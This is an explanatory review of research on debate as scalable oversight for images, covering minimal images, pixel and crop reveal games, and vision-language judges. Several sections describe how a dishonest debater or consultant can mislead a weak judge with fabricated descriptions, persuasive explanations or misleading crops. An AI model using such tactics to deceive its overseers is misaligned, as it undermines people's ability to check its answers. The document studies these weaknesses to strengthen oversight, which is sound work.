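Recognition falls steeply when a minimal image loses slightly more of its content. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* reports that in the 2016 study, the share of viewers who could name the image fell by an average of 71 percentage points. That figure uses the least recognised of the reduced versions, so a typical reduction probably has a smaller effect. Recognition of short videos also drops sharply. For clips of people rowing, *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021) reports average falls of 63 points when the researchers reduced the clip in space and 68 points when they reduced it in time.

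The last cut may remove a single component of the object or a single relation between two components. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) compares recognisable and unrecognisable versions to find these losses. It concludes that recognising the object is tied to making out its parts, because the smallest images people can name are also the smallest whose parts they can identify. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to divide the judgment further, since people seem to lose the parts and the whole together as the picture shrinks. A judge who could identify each part separately and then combine them would lose the parts one at a time.

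In a reveal game, a patch could therefore be decisive or useless depending on a few pixels at its edge. An honest player who can place the patch freely can include those pixels. On a fixed grid, like the 36 cells of the 2026 re-run, a grid line might cut through the feature that matters. The player also has to guess what the judge will see, which may be hard for someone who knows the picture shows a horse and can't help seeing one in the crop.

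Minimal images also help to judge whether the pieces an overseer sees can be large enough to recognise but small enough for others to search for attacks. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible patches of 10 by 10 pixels in 16 shades of grey. Even in pure black and white there are about 10³⁰, a number that Christiano already considers fairly unsafe. Most of those patterns would never occur in a photograph, but nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

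### Networks fail at different edges

On the crops that people could barely recognise, the computer models of 2016 showed an average gap of only 0.14. Ullman and his colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that those models lacked. Later experiments suggest that the models also had sharp drops, but on different crops.

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, took 500 photographs and had three well-known networks classify every square region of several sizes. Moving a region by one pixel, or shrinking it by two, often turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. For one network, this affected almost one region in 50 even when the regions were four fifths as wide as the picture. The researchers then showed people 40 of these pairs of regions, with each version going to a separate group of 20. People's success rates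 differed between versions by 14.5% on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56%.

*Five points to check* objects that the 2016 comparison tested machines on crops chosen for people. It reports a test that used a similar shrinking procedure to choose crops for a network called BagNet-33, whose average gap on them was 0.99. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020) also found sharp drops, using a network built to find the most informative patch of a given size. Both people and networks can evidently depend on a few pixels, but rarely on the same ones. On six of the original photographs, Srivastava and colleagues found that the minimal images of people and networks overlapped by less than 6%. People's minimal images were centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, whereas the networks' often contained mostly background.

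These networks are old and small by today's standards, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The mismatch still matters for pixel debates because nearly all of them have used a network as the judge. A patch whose edge happens to change the network's answer could help either player, since right answers turned wrong about as often as wrong ones turned right. A human judge's answer would be harder to change this way.

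### A coarse view of the whole picture

A debater with a fixed number of pixels could use them to show a coarse version of the whole picture instead of a sharp piece of it. Searston, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *How Low Can You Go?*, describe a 2009 experiment in which Torralba asked 28 people to sort 240 pictures of scenes into 12 kinds, such as kitchen, office, forest and beach. People were right 81.8% of the time with 32 by 32 colour pixels and 18.4% with 4 by 4, while guessing would give 8.3%.

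A sharp 32-by-32-pixel crop covers one sixty-fourth of a 256-by-256 photograph. In a kitchen, it might show only part of a cupboard door. For recognising scenes, a coarse view of the whole photograph is therefore usually a better use of the same 1,024 pixels. Objects may be different, since a sharp crop with a tenth as many pixels is sometimes enough to name one. The experiments didn't compare coarse views and sharp crops of the same pictures.

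Searston and her colleagues reduced pictures of paintings, birds and faces to as little as a single pixel, enlarged to fill the same space on the screen. In one experiment, 50 students looked at 12 pictures and then said which of another 12 they had seen before. In the other, another 50 students saw pairs of pictures and said whether both belonged to the same category. The students were not told the categories, which were hawks and owls, cubist and impressionist paintings, and male and female faces. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

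| Pixels in the picture | Seen before? | Same category? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Scores for a single pixel were impressive in the memory test, but remembering a beige square doesn't require knowing that it came from a face. In the category test, which is closer to a judge's task, scores for a single pixel were not reliably better than guessing in the main analysis, and 16 pixels helped only a little. Scores stayed modest even at 128 by 128, perhaps because the students had to work out for themselves which differences counted, whereas a judge who knows that the choice is between a hawk and an owl has an easier task.

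The method used to shrink these pictures keeps one pixel from each block instead of averaging the block. A 4 by 4 picture is therefore 16 evenly spaced pixels from the original image, and debaters could reveal those same pixels under the ordinary rules. A judge who fixed the grid in advance would stop a liar from choosing misleading pixels, but would also stop the honest player from choosing helpful ones.

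Averages would make a better small picture, and debaters could establish them by the halving method used to count white pixels. Suppose Alice shrinks a 256 by 256 photograph to 32 by 32 and states the average colour of each block of 64 pixels. If one of her averages is wrong, Bob can expose it in six halvings. If he challenges nothing, the judge can trust the whole small picture, but would still have to recognise the scene in it. At one block a second, Alice would need about 17 minutes to describe the small picture, compared with more than 33 hours for the full copy that the cat-or-dog player imagined.

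### Objects made of dots

Some pictures contain no informative pieces. For *Constellations*, Khajuria, Tulver and colleagues took the outline of an object from a photograph, replaced it with evenly spaced dots and scattered more dots of the same size at random. They made 3,533 sets of images this way, covering 1,215 objects. A dot on the outline looks exactly like a random one, so a judge who is shown one learns nothing about the object.

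People can usually find the object if they see all the dots. In a test with no time limit, viewers traced the outline they saw with a stylus and wrote down what it was. They were right 83.4% of the time and took 24 seconds on average, though some images took more than two minutes. They could ask for a version with less noise, which somewhat inflates the success rate. CLIP, the network that supplied concept scores in the later Merlin-Arthur experiments, scored close to chance on the same kind of picture. Neither CLIP nor the viewers had been trained on dot patterns.

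Viewers thought aloud, and many proposed an object, tested it against the dots and revised their guess. One started with an animal and ended with a hairdryer. This is encouraging for debate in one respect, because a debater who says "it's a hairdryer, and the handle is here" could save the judge most of the search.

However, a liar could also offer an outline. One viewer saw an acorn in the dots for a dog, and another saw a car in the dots for a pair of glasses. According to Khajuria and colleagues, 97.1% of the guesses were valid, and on about one trial in seven, people apparently found an object that fitted the dots but wasn't the hidden one. Alice and Bob could each trace a figure through genuine dots. The judge would then have to decide which figure fits better, and with only six dots revealed, almost any object would fit.

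### Which claims could a few patches settle?

Suppose the debaters may reveal a few patches of their choice, each about the size of a minimal image. Claims about the colour of a single pixel are the easiest to settle. If Alice says a pixel on a parked car is orange and Bob says it is white, revealing the pixel shows who is right, but not what colour the car is, because white paint can look orange at sunset.

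The presence of a part is nearly as easy to show if the part is distinctive. The Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*, an account of the 2016 study for general readers, mentions that a curved handle is enough to suggest a cup. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* describes a thought experiment in which a hammer is missing either its head or its handle. If Bob claims that the hammer is a paintbrush, a patch of wooden handle doesn't settle the question, but a patch that shows the metal head should. A patch can also show that a pale pixel belongs to a whisker, which the single pixels in the cat-or-dog game couldn't do. It is much harder to show that a part is absent, since a mug that seems to have no handle may have one on the far side.

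Texture depends on the size of the patch and on how far the texture extends. Suppose Alice says that a green area is a lawn and Bob says it is artificial turf. People can still make out features of 3 by 3 pixels, according to *Fast discrimination of fragmentary images*, but a patch that small would show slightly different greens in either case. A larger one might show a weed or a brown blade. Bob could answer that the weed is growing through a gap in the turf, and Alice would then need patches from all over the area. (Khajuria and his colleagues left grass, ice and sauce out of their collection because people recognise them mainly by texture, so an outline doesn't help with them either.)

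Patches can establish a minimum count but rarely an exact one. If Alice says a flock contains nine birds and Bob says seven, four patches with a bird in each prove only that there are at least four. Repeatedly halving the picture, as in the white-pixel count, works better, and the debaters can stop once the disputed area fits in a patch. They need a rule for birds that straddle a dividing line, such as counting each bird where its beak is. They also have to agree on what counts as a bird, which may be difficult if a dark speck could be a leaf.

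Some spatial relations are easy to check because the judge knows where each patch came from. If one patch shows a cup and another a plate, the judge can see which is further left. Connections over a distance are harder to check. Suppose a photograph shows two people and two dogs on leads, and the leads cross. Alice says the man is holding the spaniel's lead. A patch at his hand shows a lead and so does a patch at the spaniel's collar, but neither shows that they are the same lead. A patch at the crossing might help if the leads have different colours. If they look alike, the judge has to follow them through the whole tangle.

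Relations within a single patch don't have this problem, and they may be enough to recognise many objects. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* finds that networks learn to use spatial relations when pictures have little texture, but that the features they need to recognise sketches mostly span no more than 4% to 5% of the image. People might not manage with such small regions, since they and networks rely on different ones.

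Claims about facial expressions are the hardest of these to settle. Alice says that a woman in a photograph is amused, and Bob says she is embarrassed. Alice reveals the raised corners of her mouth, which fit both descriptions. Bob reveals her eyes, which are looking away, but she might be looking at someone who told a joke. Each patch affects how the judge interprets the others, so the judge can't rule on them one at a time. Revealing more patches gradually shows the judge the whole face, and people who can see the whole face may still disagree about what she feels.

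## Arguments in words about images, with models as judges

A patch shows the judge what one spot in a photograph looks like, but not what the spot is part of. People arguing about a photograph can explain that in words, as the players of the cat-or-dog game did. The machine players had no words, apart from the one-bit messages of the 2026 re-run. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, can now both argue and judge.

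### Arguing with features larger than pixels

Debaters can present more than single pixels without using language. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) stage debates about a classifier's answer in which each argument is a learned visual feature. One agent argues for the class the classifier predicts, and the other argues for the class it ranks second.

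The features come from inside the classifier, which turns a picture into lists of numbers that summarise visual patterns before it picks a class. For every class, Kori and colleagues build a codebook of typical patterns, and they train a second classifier to reproduce the first one's predictions from codebook entries alone. In a debate, the agents take turns presenting one entry from the codebook of the class they defend. Each agent scores the predicted class with its own network. If the opponent's feature lowers that score, the agent treats it as an attack on the prediction, and otherwise as support.

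The exchanges are "free" because the agents may disagree about whether a feature counts for or against a conclusion. Kori and colleagues compare this to two people choosing a pizzeria. One mentions the pineapple on the pizza as a reason to stay away, but the other likes pineapple and takes it as a reason to go. The debate ends when the agents agree or when new features add little to the earlier ones.

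They tested the method on photographs of animal faces (the AFHQ dataset) and human faces (FFHQ), with four measures. These are the results for one network trained on correct labels:

| Measure | What it counts | Animal faces | Human faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | debated features lead to the class the classifier predicted | 99% | 96% |
| Correctness | codebook features lead to the true class | 78% | 96% |
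| Consensus | both agents end up with the same view | 24% | 42% |
| Persuasion rate | the opponent comes round to the proponent's view | 27% | 33% |

Conventional explanation methods, which mark the important regions of a picture, reached at most 70% completeness on the animals and 74% on the people. Low consensus is a good sign here, because Kori and colleagues train the agents to disagree. They take frequent agreement to mean that features of one class have leaked into another class's codebook.

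All of this work explains a classifier rather than overseeing a stronger agent. Completeness measures agreement with the classifier, whether or not the classifier is right. On human faces it was 97% even for a network with random, untrained weights, which classified only 48% of the images correctly. No judge has to learn the truth from the exchange, and a debate that accurately shows a bad classifier's reasons counts as a success. The features also have no names, so for now a person looking at one has to recognise what it shows. Kori and colleagues suggest asking experts to work out what the features mean.

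### A judge who only reads about the picture

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) hides the image from the judge, as the pixel game does, but its debaters argue in words instead of revealing pixels. Two vision-language models see an image and debate a question about it before a judge that can process only text. The questions come from the collections MME (yes-or-no questions, many about perception), MathVista (mathematics with figures) and MMMU (college-level problems with images).

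Adhikari and Lapata used four models of about seven billion parameters as debaters and a larger language model as the judge. Every model first answered every question. Two models debated a question only if their answers differed, and each defended its own answer, so neither had to argue for an answer it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge read the arguments and a detailed description of the image from each debater. It was instructed to rate each premise for relevance and plausibility, and to check whether each debater's argument fitted its own description. In consultancy, one model defended its answer for two rounds while the judge asked it questions.

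The table gives the share of correct answers on the questions where each model disagreed with another.

| Model | On its own | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate came out ahead in every row, but the large gains at the top are easier to get than they look, because Molmo-O is usually wrong when it disagrees with another model. A judge could improve a lot on Molmo-O's answers by siding with the other model. The bottom row is a harder test, and there the judge's accuracy after a debate was 5.5 points above the best model's own but only 0.6 points above consultancy with that model. Both protocols made the answers worse when the two debaters were very unequal, as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL were on MME.

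Adhikari and Lapata also compared how often each model convinced the judge with how often it was right. The two rates roughly matched in debates, but most consultants convinced the judge much more often than they were right. Part of this difference arises because, when two debaters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right and at most one wins, so they can't both win more often than they are right. A trusting judge, however, can accept everything a consultant says.

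The judge's written reasons were useful as training material. Adhikari and Lapata trained LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model that had not taken part, on reasons from the debates and tested it on a collection left out of the training. Its average score rose from 45.3% to 52.1%, while training on reasons from consultancy lowered it to 43.4%. LLaVA-1.5 learned from debates to answer without one, as a classifier trained on debate outcomes had in the 2019 experiment, but this time the judge had never been trained on labelled examples of the task.

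Nothing the judge receives about the image is guaranteed to be true, though. It can notice a contradiction or an implausible claim, but a consistent description of things that aren't in the picture would pass. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge with a hallucinated description, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

An earlier experiment at Google DeepMind gave the judge full access to the images. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks of 128 questions each, including one task with images from MMMU. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model in the study that could take images, so it played the debaters, the consultant and the judge. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge was significantly less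 accurate with consultancy than with the other methods. Debate did not differ significantly from letting the judge answer alone (p = 0.11, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine if there were no real difference).

That result is mostly of historical interest now, and it is little evidence about weak judges, because the judge saw as much of the image as the debaters did and saw it equally well. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the speaker defended the answer it believed. That answer was right on 71% of the image questions. In consultancy, judges tended to go along with the speaker's choice whether it was right or wrong. When the speaker had an opponent, judges caught wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones somewhat less often.

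### Whether the judge checks the picture

A judge who has the image can check every statement against it, but might not do so. The same problem arises in debates without images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates about code and logic puzzles, and found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken, and summarised its objections as if they were testimony.

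Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how much text can sway a judge that can also see the image. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting the answer. The questions were about medical images, charts and scenes that tend to make models see things that aren't there. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. This fell to 29.7% with an ordinary explanation and 29.9% with deliberately persuasive arguments, so the persuasive techniques added nothing on average.

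The explanations also made the judges more likely to accept right answers. Wrongful rejections fell from 23.3% to 12.6% with an ordinary explanation. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's general tendency to say yes from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanations clearly increased that tendency but produced no clear change in ability on average.

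A single explanation with no opponent is consultancy, where a judge who says yes too easily will accept false claims. In a debate, both answers come with a plausible explanation, so a general leniency towards explained answers could largely cancel out, though the experiment didn't test this. If it does cancel out, the judge would tell the answers apart about as well as it did without explanations, because fluent explanations did little to improve that ability.

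The judges used the images, since replacing them with blank ones reduced the judges' ability to tell right from wrong in 40 of 44 comparisons. Even on a set of easy questions, where the judges answered 93.2% correctly on their own, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. The effect was larger in the open models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejections on the main set rose, although Luna was swayed on a separate set of pictures.

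Telling a judge to be conservative, or to work out its own answer before judging, helped on average but not for every model. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, examined the second remedy more closely. They took 499 pictures of odd scenes, where common sense suggests the wrong answer, and paired each with a false sentence supporting that answer. In one condition, the model received the picture and sentence together. In the other two, it first described the picture, with or without seeing the sentence, and a second call to the same model then decided from the description and the sentence alone.

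| Model | Picture and false text together | Described with the text in view | Described before seeing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 could evidently make out far more of these pictures than its score of 7.9% reflects. But the collapse depended on how the false text was written. When a different model wrote the text for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with both picture and text. Looking first also hurt some models, perhaps because they had been using the text to work out what to look for. Part of the improvement also comes from the second step, where the model is instructed to favour a confident description over conflicting text.

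A debate judge faces the same trade-off. If it describes the picture before reading the arguments, the debaters can't influence its description, but they also can't point it to the detail that decides the question.

### When a verdict does not follow the picture

An obvious test of whether a judge looks is to change the picture and see if the verdict changes. Suppose a chart has a bar at 40 and an argument says the bar is at 60. The judge should reject the argument. If someone redraws the bar at 60, the judge should accept the same argument. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, turn this into a grounding score:

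grounding score = P(verdict changes after the edit) − P(verdict changes after a harmless re-encoding of the image)

A judge who never looks scores 0, but so does one who looks and can't make out the edit. To tell them apart, Khanbayov and Kurban add a detection test on the original chart. The judge scores a correct argument and a copy with one false visual detail, and the detection rate is how often the correct one scores higher. A judge who ignores the picture should manage this at most half the time. Under some assumptions about how the judge reads the image, the two tests together give the rate of missed edits, meaning how much less often the judge reads the detail correctly after the edit than before it:

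missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − P(verdict changes after re-encoding)

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the nine judges tested, the detection rate averaged 0.87 and the grounding score 0.70. Re-encoding accounted for about 0.03 of this 0.17 gap, and missed edits for the other 0.14. On the two larger sets of images, the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits whose detail it could otherwise read. Six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset had a grounding score below 0.20 but a detection rate above one half, so anyone relying on the grounding score would have wrongly concluded that the judge ignored the picture.

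In the most striking of these six cases, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false detail in 22 science questions but had a grounding score of 0. This case is weaker than it looks because the cut-off between accepting and rejecting hid changes in the judges' scores on that dataset, so the edits may have changed the model's score without changing its verdict. In a test with bars of different heights, three of four judges did not respond more to larger edits. These tests can't fully distinguish between a judge that fails to see a detail and one that sees it but gives more weight to the text.

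### Claims in words and crops the judge can verify

Suppose a street photograph shows a red traffic light. Alice says the light is red, and Bob says it is green. If the judge can only read their arguments, Bob can make up supporting details, such as moving cars and waiting pedestrians. Both accounts are internally consistent, so the judge may side with the better writer. Bob couldn't make up details in the pixel game, where he could only choose which parts of the image to show.

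Alice can use words to split her claim into smaller ones, such as where the light is and which of its lamps is lit. But without a truthful reveal, like the single pixel in the cat-or-dog game, the judge must still take the last of these claims on trust.

A verified crop would serve the same purpose as that pixel for a vision-language judge. A debater would name a rectangle in the image, and a program holding the original would cut it out, enlarge it if asked, and show the judge the crop and its position. Kenton and colleagues used a similar tool for text, which checked whether a debater's quotation really occurred in an article hidden from the judge. On those tasks, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than with neither the debate nor the article.

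A crop of the traffic light would expose Bob's lie at once and show that the red spot is a traffic light, not a car's tail lamp. It also lets the judge look at a detail without trusting anyone's account of it. An enlarged crop could help a judge that can't make out the detail at normal size. It may do little for a judge that sees the detail and still follows the text, so it would make sense to have the judge write down what the crop shows before reading the debaters' claims about it.

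Accurate visual evidence can make a wrong answer more convincing, even to judges who can see the whole picture. In one of their tests, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the proposed answer named. When the answer was wrong, the box still marked that object correctly, but it was not the object the question asked about. The judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with an explanation, and 50.3% with both an explanation and the box.

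A crop hides the rest of the picture, which makes it easier to mislead the judge. Bob could show a green light that faces a different street. Alice would then need a wider crop to show which road the light controls, and the judge would have to work out how the two crops fit together. The rules should let a debater answer a close-up with a wider view. They should probably also limit the total area shown, or the debaters will show the judge the whole photograph.

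For an ordinary photograph, a judge might do best by looking at the whole image. In the text experiments of Kenton and colleagues, every judge, even the weakest model, did best when it read the whole article itself instead of getting the information through debaters. Crops make more sense for images that a judge can't take in at full detail, such as a survey of the sky.
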